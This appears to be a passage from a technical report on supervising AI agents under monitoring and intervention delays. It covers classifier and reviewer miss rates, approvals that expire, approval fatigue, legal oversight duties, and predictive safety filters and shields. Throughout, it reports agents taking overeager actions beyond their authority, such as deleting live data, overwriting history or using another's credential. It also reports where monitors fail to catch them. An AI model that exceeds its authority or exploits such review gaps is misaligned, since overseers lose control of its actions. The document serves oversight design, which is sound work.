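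The miss rate may be much higher when instructions are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that varied how clearly the user described the task and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The agent ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the figures may not hold for current versions.

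OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. A separate reviewer agent checks requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

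In a test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers. Like Claude Code, Codex limits repeated attempts: according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. It also reports timeouts separately from refusals, so the agent does not mistake a slow review for evidence of danger.

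Both products decide what to review largely by where an action takes place, which is only a rough guide to H. Edits inside a project folder are usually easy to reverse, but sending data off the machine is not. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own use of Codex, where connecting to an unfamiliar internet domain requires approval. But a project file may have no saved copy, and Codex's rules seem to let the agent delete it without review. Claude Code partly addresses this by checking for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them and showing the result to the classifier.

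Neither company says in these documents how long its checks take. Anthropic says each separate classifier request adds a round trip before execution, and Trębacz and colleagues list added latency among what OpenAI monitors. The language-model judge in the StepShield benchmark took less than a second per step, so the two seconds in the example above are a cautious assumption for an automatic check.

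Teams that build their own agents have to decide for themselves when checks run. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, checks on the user's request run in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time such a check fails. If the check takes two seconds and the agent sends an e-mail after one and a half, the failed check halts the run too late to stop the e-mail. The team can prevent this by setting the check to finish before the agent starts.

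Even then, the check covers only the request, not what the agent does later. Checks attached to individual tools run before each call, but they do not cover some built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing the run for approval before shell commands, cancellations and other sensitive actions. For authorised cybersecurity work, it also recommends refusing any action whose review times out.

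### Rejections that arrive after dependent steps

An action reviewed in parallel can become irreversible before its own H runs out if the agent's next step uses the result. Suppose an agent changes a price list, which the team could restore for days, and a reviewer starts checking the change. A minute later, the agent e-mails customers quotations based on the new prices. The reviewer rejects the change after five minutes, but the time available was only the one minute before the quotations went out.

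Stopping all work until the review ends would avoid this but bring back the full delay. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracing which planned actions depend on the one under review. The agent holds only the steps that would use the reviewed action's result and continues with everything else. In the example, it could go on answering delivery questions while the quotations wait. Once the reviewer decides, the program checks the held steps again before running them.

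*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a way to build such a pause. When an action needs approval, the program saves the call and gives the agent a reference number and an estimated wait. The agent can then work on other tasks or tell the user about the delay. The program later sends a message that resumes the suspended work with exactly the parameters the reviewer saw.

Following data from one step to the next misses some dependencies. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives the example of a team that has spent nine of the ten credits it may spend each day. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit, from different accounts. Neither transfer uses the other's result, and each is acceptable alone, but together they bring the total to eleven. The agents depend on each other only through the shared limit, so the program has to track limits as well as data.

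Reviewing actions in batches is often simpler. The agent works on a separate copy, or saves its e-mails as drafts, and a reviewer approves the whole set before it takes effect. The agent waits once instead of many times, and a rejection leaves the live system untouched. Software teams already review code this way, using pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers at Adobe let the agent build and check web pages without asking, then review the finished pull requests.

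Batches don't suit work that depends on outside replies, because an agent can't get a reply to an e-mail until the e-mail is sent. A large batch also takes longer to review, which leaves more time for circumstances to change.

Even a timely rejection may not stop an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which may record a rejection while the action can still run, from an effective gate, which changes what the agent can do next. A team can test its gate by rejecting a harmless action and checking that it does not run.

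### Approvals that go out of date

Waiting also creates a problem, because the situation may change between the review and the action. In Peng's budget example, a reviewer might start considering the first transfer when the team has spent nine credits. If the second transfer goes through before the reviewer approves the first, the approval is based on an outdated total.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reproduced this kind of failure with live models. One session read a protected file and asked for permission to change it. Before the answer came, a second session obtained its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first approval arrived, the program confirmed that the requester, the file, the type of operation and the permissions were in order. It did not check which version of the file the first session had read, so it overwrote the newer one. This was a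 single run, so it does not show how often the failure happens.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals expire in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to servers. They rechecked each proposed action, unchanged and under the same rule, against the system's state eight control steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions that had been acceptable no longer were. A two-second review would delay an action by eight steps in a system that adjusts itself every quarter of a second.

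Faster review would help in only some of these systems. In a simulated online marketplace, 16.5% of all verdicts had changed after one step and 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, nearly half had changed after one step, and further delay made little difference. These shares also include refusals that would have become approvals.

Shraga and colleagues tested a remedy that gives each approval an expiry time. This time is the distance to the safety limit divided by the recent rate of change, similar to how process engineers estimate the time available after an alarm. If a network may lose up to 10% of its messages, now loses 6%, and its loss rate has recently changed by one percentage point per step, the approval lasts about four steps. If an approval has expired, the system takes a fallback action instead.

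This reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. Some of the reduction could come from refusing more actions, but average performance in the sensor network stayed the same. In the main experiment, approvals came from a fixed rule, not a language model. The estimate can also still fail to keep up with a sudden change.

For many agent actions, the program can check the actual state instead of estimating how long an approval will last. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends confirming several things immediately before a consequential action:

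- the item to be changed is still the one the reviewer saw
- the policy is the same, and nobody has revoked the authority to act
- the action is within the approved scope
- no one has already used the approval

The program has to make these checks and the change as one indivisible operation. Otherwise another agent could alter the file in between.

Limiting each approval to one use also prevents repeated actions, for example when a program retries a payment because it never received confirmation of the first attempt. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the state at the time it was given as well. If a reviewer approves an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the old approval no longer authorises the payment.

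Rechecking can waste the reviewer's work, because the program may refuse an action the reviewer has just approved. Peng describes an alternative called reservation, in which the program sets aside the credit for the one-credit transfer during the review and refuses other requests that would need it. The approval then stays valid, but a slow reviewer can keep other agents from using money that may never be spent. Reserving scarce resources therefore makes sense when reviews are short, but rechecking is better when they are long.

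### Reversibility in law and official guidance

Under Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, organisations should define points at which a person must approve an action. The framework lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. An international group of AI safety experts that met in Singapore in May 2026 also recommended matching human oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. On that view, a team can relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

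EU law is less specific. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt high-risk systems, but it does not specify which actions they must approve in advance. Nannini and colleagues conclude that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is not enough if doing so would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Their examples of irreversible actions include sending e-mails to third parties, making payments and changing production databases. Where the risk would be unacceptable, the system needs confirmation before the action, an undo where technically possible, or limits on what the agent may do by itself. They argue that the law does not require prior approval if the remaining risk is acceptable.

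*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. When an action's H is near zero, though, nobody can override the result once the action has run, so the ability to override seems to depend on holding the action before execution. Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical, pointing out that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

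*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to agents is not effective enough, the law would also require providers to design for oversight in advance. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that having a person review every action before it happens would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose.

### When approval becomes a habit

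Approval fatigue is a serious objection to blocking review, because when people approve actions without reading them, review adds delay without making the actions safer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The steps users take to avoid the requests are stronger evidence. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without asking. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

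Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to permission requests. A research company gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

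The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, these two facts don't easily explain such a large gap.

Requiring approval for fewer actions would not be enough on its own. In the example of 200 actions, a reviewer who had to approve only ten would never reach the fiftieth request, but the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Having a person approve everything that the automatic check has passed would also add little. In Anthropic's study, people caught only six commands that auto mode had allowed.

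People may review larger decisions better than small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users read the plans. A plan or a finished batch also gives the reviewer context that a single command lacks.

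Human review is most useful where the automatic check lacks information. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and only the user knows whether the request covered that.

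One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all coding but personally checks each code review the agent writes for other teams before it goes out. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

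## Using prediction to make up for delay

An approval can go out of date while the reviewer is still reading, and so can a correction on its way to the agent. When holding the action would take too long, a supervisor can use a predictor to estimate what the situation will be when a command takes effect, and choose the command accordingly. Control engineers have used predictors since the 1950s, and in some systems they remove most of the harm caused by delay. Whether predictors can work as well for an AI agent depends on how well anyone can model what the agent will do next.

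### Counting the commands already on their way

Suppose the program that keeps a website at 100 servers starts from 60. Its readings are one minute old and its orders take two minutes to have an effect, so the total delay is three minutes. If it orders enough servers each minute to close the gap in its latest reading, it orders 40 servers three times before the first 40 appear in its readings. The count climbs to 180, then swings back and forth by more each time.

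A predictor avoids this in three steps:

1. Take the last reading.
2. Add every order already sent that the reading does not yet include.
3. Treat the result as the count when a new order would take effect, and order only the remaining gap.

In the table, ten servers crash at minute 4.

| Minute | Last reading | Pending orders | Predicted count | New order | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
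| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 6 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 7 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The program no longer overshoots, because it has a complete record of its own orders and can predict their effects. But the crash still takes three minutes to repair. The program can't predict the crash from its past orders, so it has to wait for the reading and then for the new order to take effect.

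Otto Smith published a general version of this method in 1957. As Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, explains, the Smith predictor runs a model of the system on the commands sent so far and computes the output with and without the delay. It then corrects the latest measurement by the difference:

predicted output = measured output + (model output without delay − model output with delay)

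For the server count, this difference is the sum of the pending orders. If the model is exact, the delay drops out of the equation that determines whether the loop is stable. An engineer can then tune the controller as if there were no delay, and the system responds to a new target as a delay-free system would, but later.

Smith's original design does not work for harm that grows by itself. Mirkin shows that the growth remains in the system's response to outside disturbances, whatever controller the engineer chooses. Later designs avoid the problem by predicting the state directly from the latest measurement. When a few separate corrections are pending, the prediction is

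predicted harm = exp(pT) · x − Σ exp(p·sᵢ) · uᵢ

where x is the last reading, T the total delay and p the growth rate. Each pending correction i removes uᵢ units of harm, and sᵢ is the time between its arrival and the arrival of the new command.

Suppose false entries in a knowledge base double every ten minutes. The last reading showed 50, and a new clean-up order will take effect 20 minutes after that reading. Uncorrected, the 50 entries would grow to 200 by then. An earlier order will remove 60 entries at the ten-minute mark, which would otherwise have doubled to 120. The new order should therefore be sized for 80 entries rather than the 50 in the last reading.

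If the model is exact and the delay is known, a controller that acts on this prediction is as stable as one without delay, however long the delay is. The limit of about 2.9 doublings then no longer applies.

### When the model or the delay is wrong

Prediction errors grow along with the harm, so a longer delay requires a more accurate model. If the false entries actually double every eight minutes, there will be about 140 when the order arrives instead of the predicted 80. An error of five entries in the reading grows to 20 after two doublings and 40 after three.

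Predicting with the wrong delay can also make a stable loop unstable. Suppose ordered servers take three minutes to arrive, but the predictor is still set for two. At minute 3 the first 40 servers have arrived, but the reading is a minute old and still shows 60. With a two-minute delay, that reading would already include them, so the program stops counting them as pending and orders 40 more. The count reaches 140 at minute 6, falls to 60 at minute 10, and the swings keep growing. Correcting only half the predicted gap each time would let the count settle again.

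The program can calculate the age of a reading from its timestamp, but the time a command will need is uncertain until the command has taken effect. The program can reduce this uncertainty by having the receiving system confirm each command as it takes effect, and by counting the command as pending until then.

### Safety filters that look ahead

A safety filter sits between a controller and the system, and changes a command only if it would lead to danger. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows h to fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

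rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

Suppose h is the money left in an agent's budget and α is 0.1 per minute. The agent may spend up to $10 a minute when it has $100 left, and up to $1 a minute when it has $10 left.

Suppose a new spending limit takes three minutes to take effect. The agent is spending $10 a minute and has $100 left, so it will have $70 when the limit takes effect. The filter should set a limit of $7 a minute, not $10. If the delay is actually five minutes, only $50 will remain and the right limit would have been $5 a minute, so the filter needs a margin for error in the assumed delay.

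*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a car whose acceleration and braking commands took 1.2 seconds to take effect. The car was travelling at 20 metres per second, 105 metres behind a slower vehicle. A filter that checked the current state braked too late, and the car violated both the safe following distance and the limit on braking force. A filter that checked the predicted state kept the car within both limits. It issued the same braking commands as it would have without delay, but 1.2 seconds earlier, so they took effect on time. No filter could have influenced the first 1.2 seconds, so the method also requires that the commands already sent are safe.

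When Kiss and colleagues gave the predictor too short a delay, 0.6 seconds, the car came too close again. Adding a margin restored safety. The margin has to be at least as large as the greatest effect the prediction error can have on the filter's output. If it is smaller, the car may leave the safe region, but only by a bounded amount that grows with the error. The margin is largest near the edge of the safe region and shrinks further inside, so it interferes little with ordinary driving. A margin on following distance requires more braking, which can conflict with a margin on braking force, and sometimes no command satisfies both.

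If the delay is unknown, the filter can estimate it. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (Kim, Daş and colleagues, 2024) starts with a range of possible delays and rules out those that do not fit the system's recent motion. The range can only shrink, and the margin shrinks with it. In simulations of one truck following another, with true delays of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the average h fell by 88%, from 4.39 with a fixed range to 0.51 with the shrinking one. The truck stayed safe while following much more closely. The paper gives the reduction as 99.78%, which does not match its own figures.

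The range stops shrinking if the commands stay constant, because every possible delay then gives the same predicted motion. A team that runs agents faces a similar limit, since it learns how long a stop takes only by sending a stop command. Kim and colleagues also assume a constant delay, but stopping an agent may take two seconds in one run and half an hour in another.

A simpler approach is to look further ahead than the longest likely delay. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) describes a filter that does not estimate the delay. Instead, it checks the state the system would reach if each command stayed in force for several steps. In a simulation with a one-step delay, the system broke its limits when the filter looked one step ahead but stayed within them when it looked three steps ahead.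 The check is approximate because the real command changes at every step.

| What the team knows about the delay | What the filter needs |
|---|---|
| Its exact value | An exact model, and no extra margin |
| An estimate with a known maximum error | A margin that covers the effect of the prediction error |
| A range that contains it | A margin for the whole range, which can shrink as the filter learns |
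| Only that it is shorter than some number of steps | A look-ahead longer than that number |

All of these results come from simulations of vehicles, aircraft or simple mathematical systems with well-understood equations of motion.

### Shields that assume the worst

A shield also corrects unsafe actions, but it works with a finite list of states and actions instead of equations of motion. Engineers compute it by solving a safety game between the agent and its surroundings, which are modeled as an opponent trying to cause an unsafe state. The solution gives, for each state, every action after which the agent can still stay safe whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows those actions and replaces any other.

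Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, extended this to late observations. With a delay of three steps, the shield has the state from three steps ago and the agent's actions since then, but no information about what the surroundings did in the meantime. In effect, the agent has to fix each action three steps in advance, and the action must be safe in every state the surroundings could have produced. The researchers solve the game for a delay of one step, then two, then three, discarding lost states after each round because a state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one. Computing the shield for two cars at a crossing took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three.

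They tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with its standard driver made reckless. Each step lasted half a second. In one test another car approached an intersection, and in the other pedestrians stood near a crosswalk. A pedestrian could move one metre per step, so after a delay of three steps they might be three metres from where the car last detected them. The shield therefore braked earlier as the delay grew. It also switched on and off several times in a single approach, because it acted on worst cases that often did not happen. No cars collided, and the pedestrian rule also held, although rounding in the model sometimes left the shield with no permitted action.

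A simpler test shows the downside of this caution. A robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent a collision. The figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

| Delay, in steps | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% less than without delay. The shield kept its guarantee by forbidding moves that would usually have been harmless.

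### What a language-model agent leaves out of the model

These methods need a model of the controlled system, a record of the commands sent and a limit on what else can happen. For a language-model agent, the record is easy to keep, but modelling the agent is harder. A supervisor who expects the agent to continue its task will not predict that it leaves the task. As with the server crash at minute 4, the supervisor learns of this departure only after the full monitoring delay (D).

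A shield must account for every action the agent could take, though it doesn't have to predict which departure will occur. An agent with unrestricted command-line access could delete or publish almost anything in one step, so a shield designed for the worst case would block almost every action.

The worst case becomes manageable when the team limits how fast the agent can do harm. Suppose an agent may spend $100 in total, and the payment system limits it to $10 a minute. If the total delay is three minutes, the agent can spend at most $30 between crossing a threshold and stopping. The team should therefore set the stop to trigger at $70:

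trigger = limit − fastest possible rate × (D + I)

where I is the intervention delay. This rule requires no forecast of the agent's behaviour. Cutting a minute from either delay lets the agent use another $10 before the stop triggers. The same calculation works for e-mails sent, records changed or servers started, provided that something other than the agent enforces the rate.

### Forecasting an action's consequences

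A supervisor can often forecast what a pending tool call will do, even without knowing why the agent chose it, because the call acts on ordinary software. Many command-line tools offer a dry run, which lists the changes a command would make without making them. A database can run a deletion inside a transaction, report how many rows were removed and then undo it. Before the PocketOS deletion, a query listing the storage volume's contents could have shown that it held the live database and its backups.

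A forecast of an action's effects can come before the harm, so it helps even when the irreversibility horizon (H) is near zero, as long as the program holds the action until the forecast is ready. It is less useful when the effects depend on what people do. A program can list who will receive an e-mail, but it can't predict what they will do with it. The forecast also goes out of date, as an approval does, so the program should repeat it immediately before the action runs.

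### Forecasting that the agent will depart from its task

Forecasting a departure is harder before the agent has proposed any harmful action. Even ordinary task failure is difficult to predict from the first part of a run. In the CatchBench results, run length accounted for most of the apparent early warning.

ProbGuard (Wang and Wei, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, attempts such forecasts by counting what happened in previous runs. An expert first writes yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system then counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. In one example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%. A probabilistic model checker uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that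 the run will never reach an unsafe state. If that chance falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard warns the agent in its prompt or halts it.

Wang and Wei measured the warning time in seven driving scenarios that ended in a violation. The scenarios used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model.

| Rule broken | Average warning, θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
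|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Stop for a red light, first scenario | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Stop for a red light, second scenario | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Stop for a red light, third scenario | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Avoid a collision, first scenario | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Avoid a collision, second scenario | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
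| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |

The loosest threshold, 0.3, gave no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios its warning came less than a second ahead. The shortest average warning, 0.01 seconds, is too short to be useful because one check takes about 0.1 seconds. In the other four scenarios, the warnings were longer than the 2.72 seconds that drivers need on average to take over from an automated car.

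Stricter thresholds give earlier warnings but should cause more false alarms. If the model's probabilities are right, nearly 70% of the runs that have just fallen below a threshold of 0.7 would have stayed safe without intervention. A strict threshold therefore suits a mild response, such as a warning or a pause, better than ending the run.

Wang and Wei also tested a household agent that ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini. Warning the agent in its prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent kept 80% of the task completion it had without monitoring. The strictest version, which halted the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion further. These results suggest that forecasts can help a language-model agent when the tasks are narrow and an expert can describe the dangerous states in advance.

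The method would be harder to apply to an agent with general access to a company's systems. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow about a million states, most of which would never appear in the recorded runs. The driving models used only 30 runs per scenario, which Wang and Wei acknowledge is far too few for the formal guarantee their method can offer. The model also assumes the next state depends only on the current one, so the state has to include anything important from earlier in the run. Above all, the model cannot give a useful probability for a danger that none of the expert's conditions describe, such as a coding agent picking up an access token from an unrelated file.

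*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) detects errors early rather than forecasting them, despite its name. It trains a small language model to read a run after each step and either let it continue or raise an alarm. The model is trained to detect the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction could have turned a failed run into a successful one. In one example, a search agent named the wrong town and a manager agent passed the answer on. The training data were about 2,300 runs of coding, mathematics and general research tasks. The researchers inserted the error in some runs and required several language models to agree on its location in others.

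Training began with pairs of records that differed by one step, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it. The model learned to let the first continue and to raise an alarm on the second. It was then rewarded for naming the right step and the agent responsible.

| Monitor | Sound runs with a false alarm | Failed runs with the decisive step correctly named |
|---|---|---|
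| AgentForesight-7B | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, was the best of the other monitors, so the main benefit of the training was fewer false alarms. The 2.4% figure is probably optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its goal, and real agents often make such mistakes and recover. Performance was weaker on research tasks than on coding and mathematics.

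When AgentForesight raised an alarm on a real failure, the step it identified as the error was on average 0.59 steps from the actual one. This doesn't measure D, because an alarm raised at step 12 may identify step 8 as the error. The monitor also reads each step together with its result, so it can raise an alarm only after the action has run. The alarm can still come in time to stop later agents from building on a wrong answer, but too late to prevent an irreversible deletion. The errors were also failures at a task rather than breaches of the agent's authority, so the results give little evidence of how well the monitor would catch a breach.

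### Which delay prediction makes up for

A reliable forecast of departures would be extremely valuable. If an alarm comes a seconds before onset, D is −a, and the stop is in time if

I < H + a

With a 15-second warning, a stop that takes ten seconds could prevent even an irreversible action. But the long warnings so far come from settings where danger builds up through states that an expert has already listed. This describes spending that approaches a limit or a disk that is filling up, but not a sudden decision to use someone else's credential.

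For a single stop, prediction therefore makes up for the intervention delay better than for the monitoring delay. After the alarm, the supervisor no longer has to guess whether the agent will depart from its task, because they can see what it is doing. They also know from a drill how long each way of stopping it takes, so they only have to forecast the harm over that period.

A forecast of the time left before harm occurs can show which way of stopping an agent will work in time, although it doesn't make any of them faster. Suppose an agent is moving two e-mails a second to the trash, and the mail program permanently deletes everything in the trash once it holds 1,000 e-mails. If the trash holds 800 when the alarm goes off, 100 seconds are left. A chat message to the agent would take three minutes to work, so the supervisor should end the process, which takes 30 seconds but throws away the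 run. If the trash held only 200 e-mails, 400 seconds would be left, and the chat message would work in time.

Prediction can make up for delay when the stop takes a fairly constant time and the harm continues at a steady or limited rate. It fails if the agent changes its behaviour while the stop is pending, or if the remaining time is shorter than the fastest stop.

When a program repeatedly corrects a number, such as a server count, prediction can make up for both the monitoring delay and the intervention delay. This works only if the program knows how the number responds to its commands and most changes come from those commands rather than from unexpected events.

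A team can check a predictor on recorded runs before relying on it. For each past command, the team compares the predicted state with the actual state when the command took effect. It then uses a high percentile of these errors as the safety margin. If that margin leaves the agent too little room to do its work, the team needs a shorter delay or a stricter limit on how fast the agent can act.
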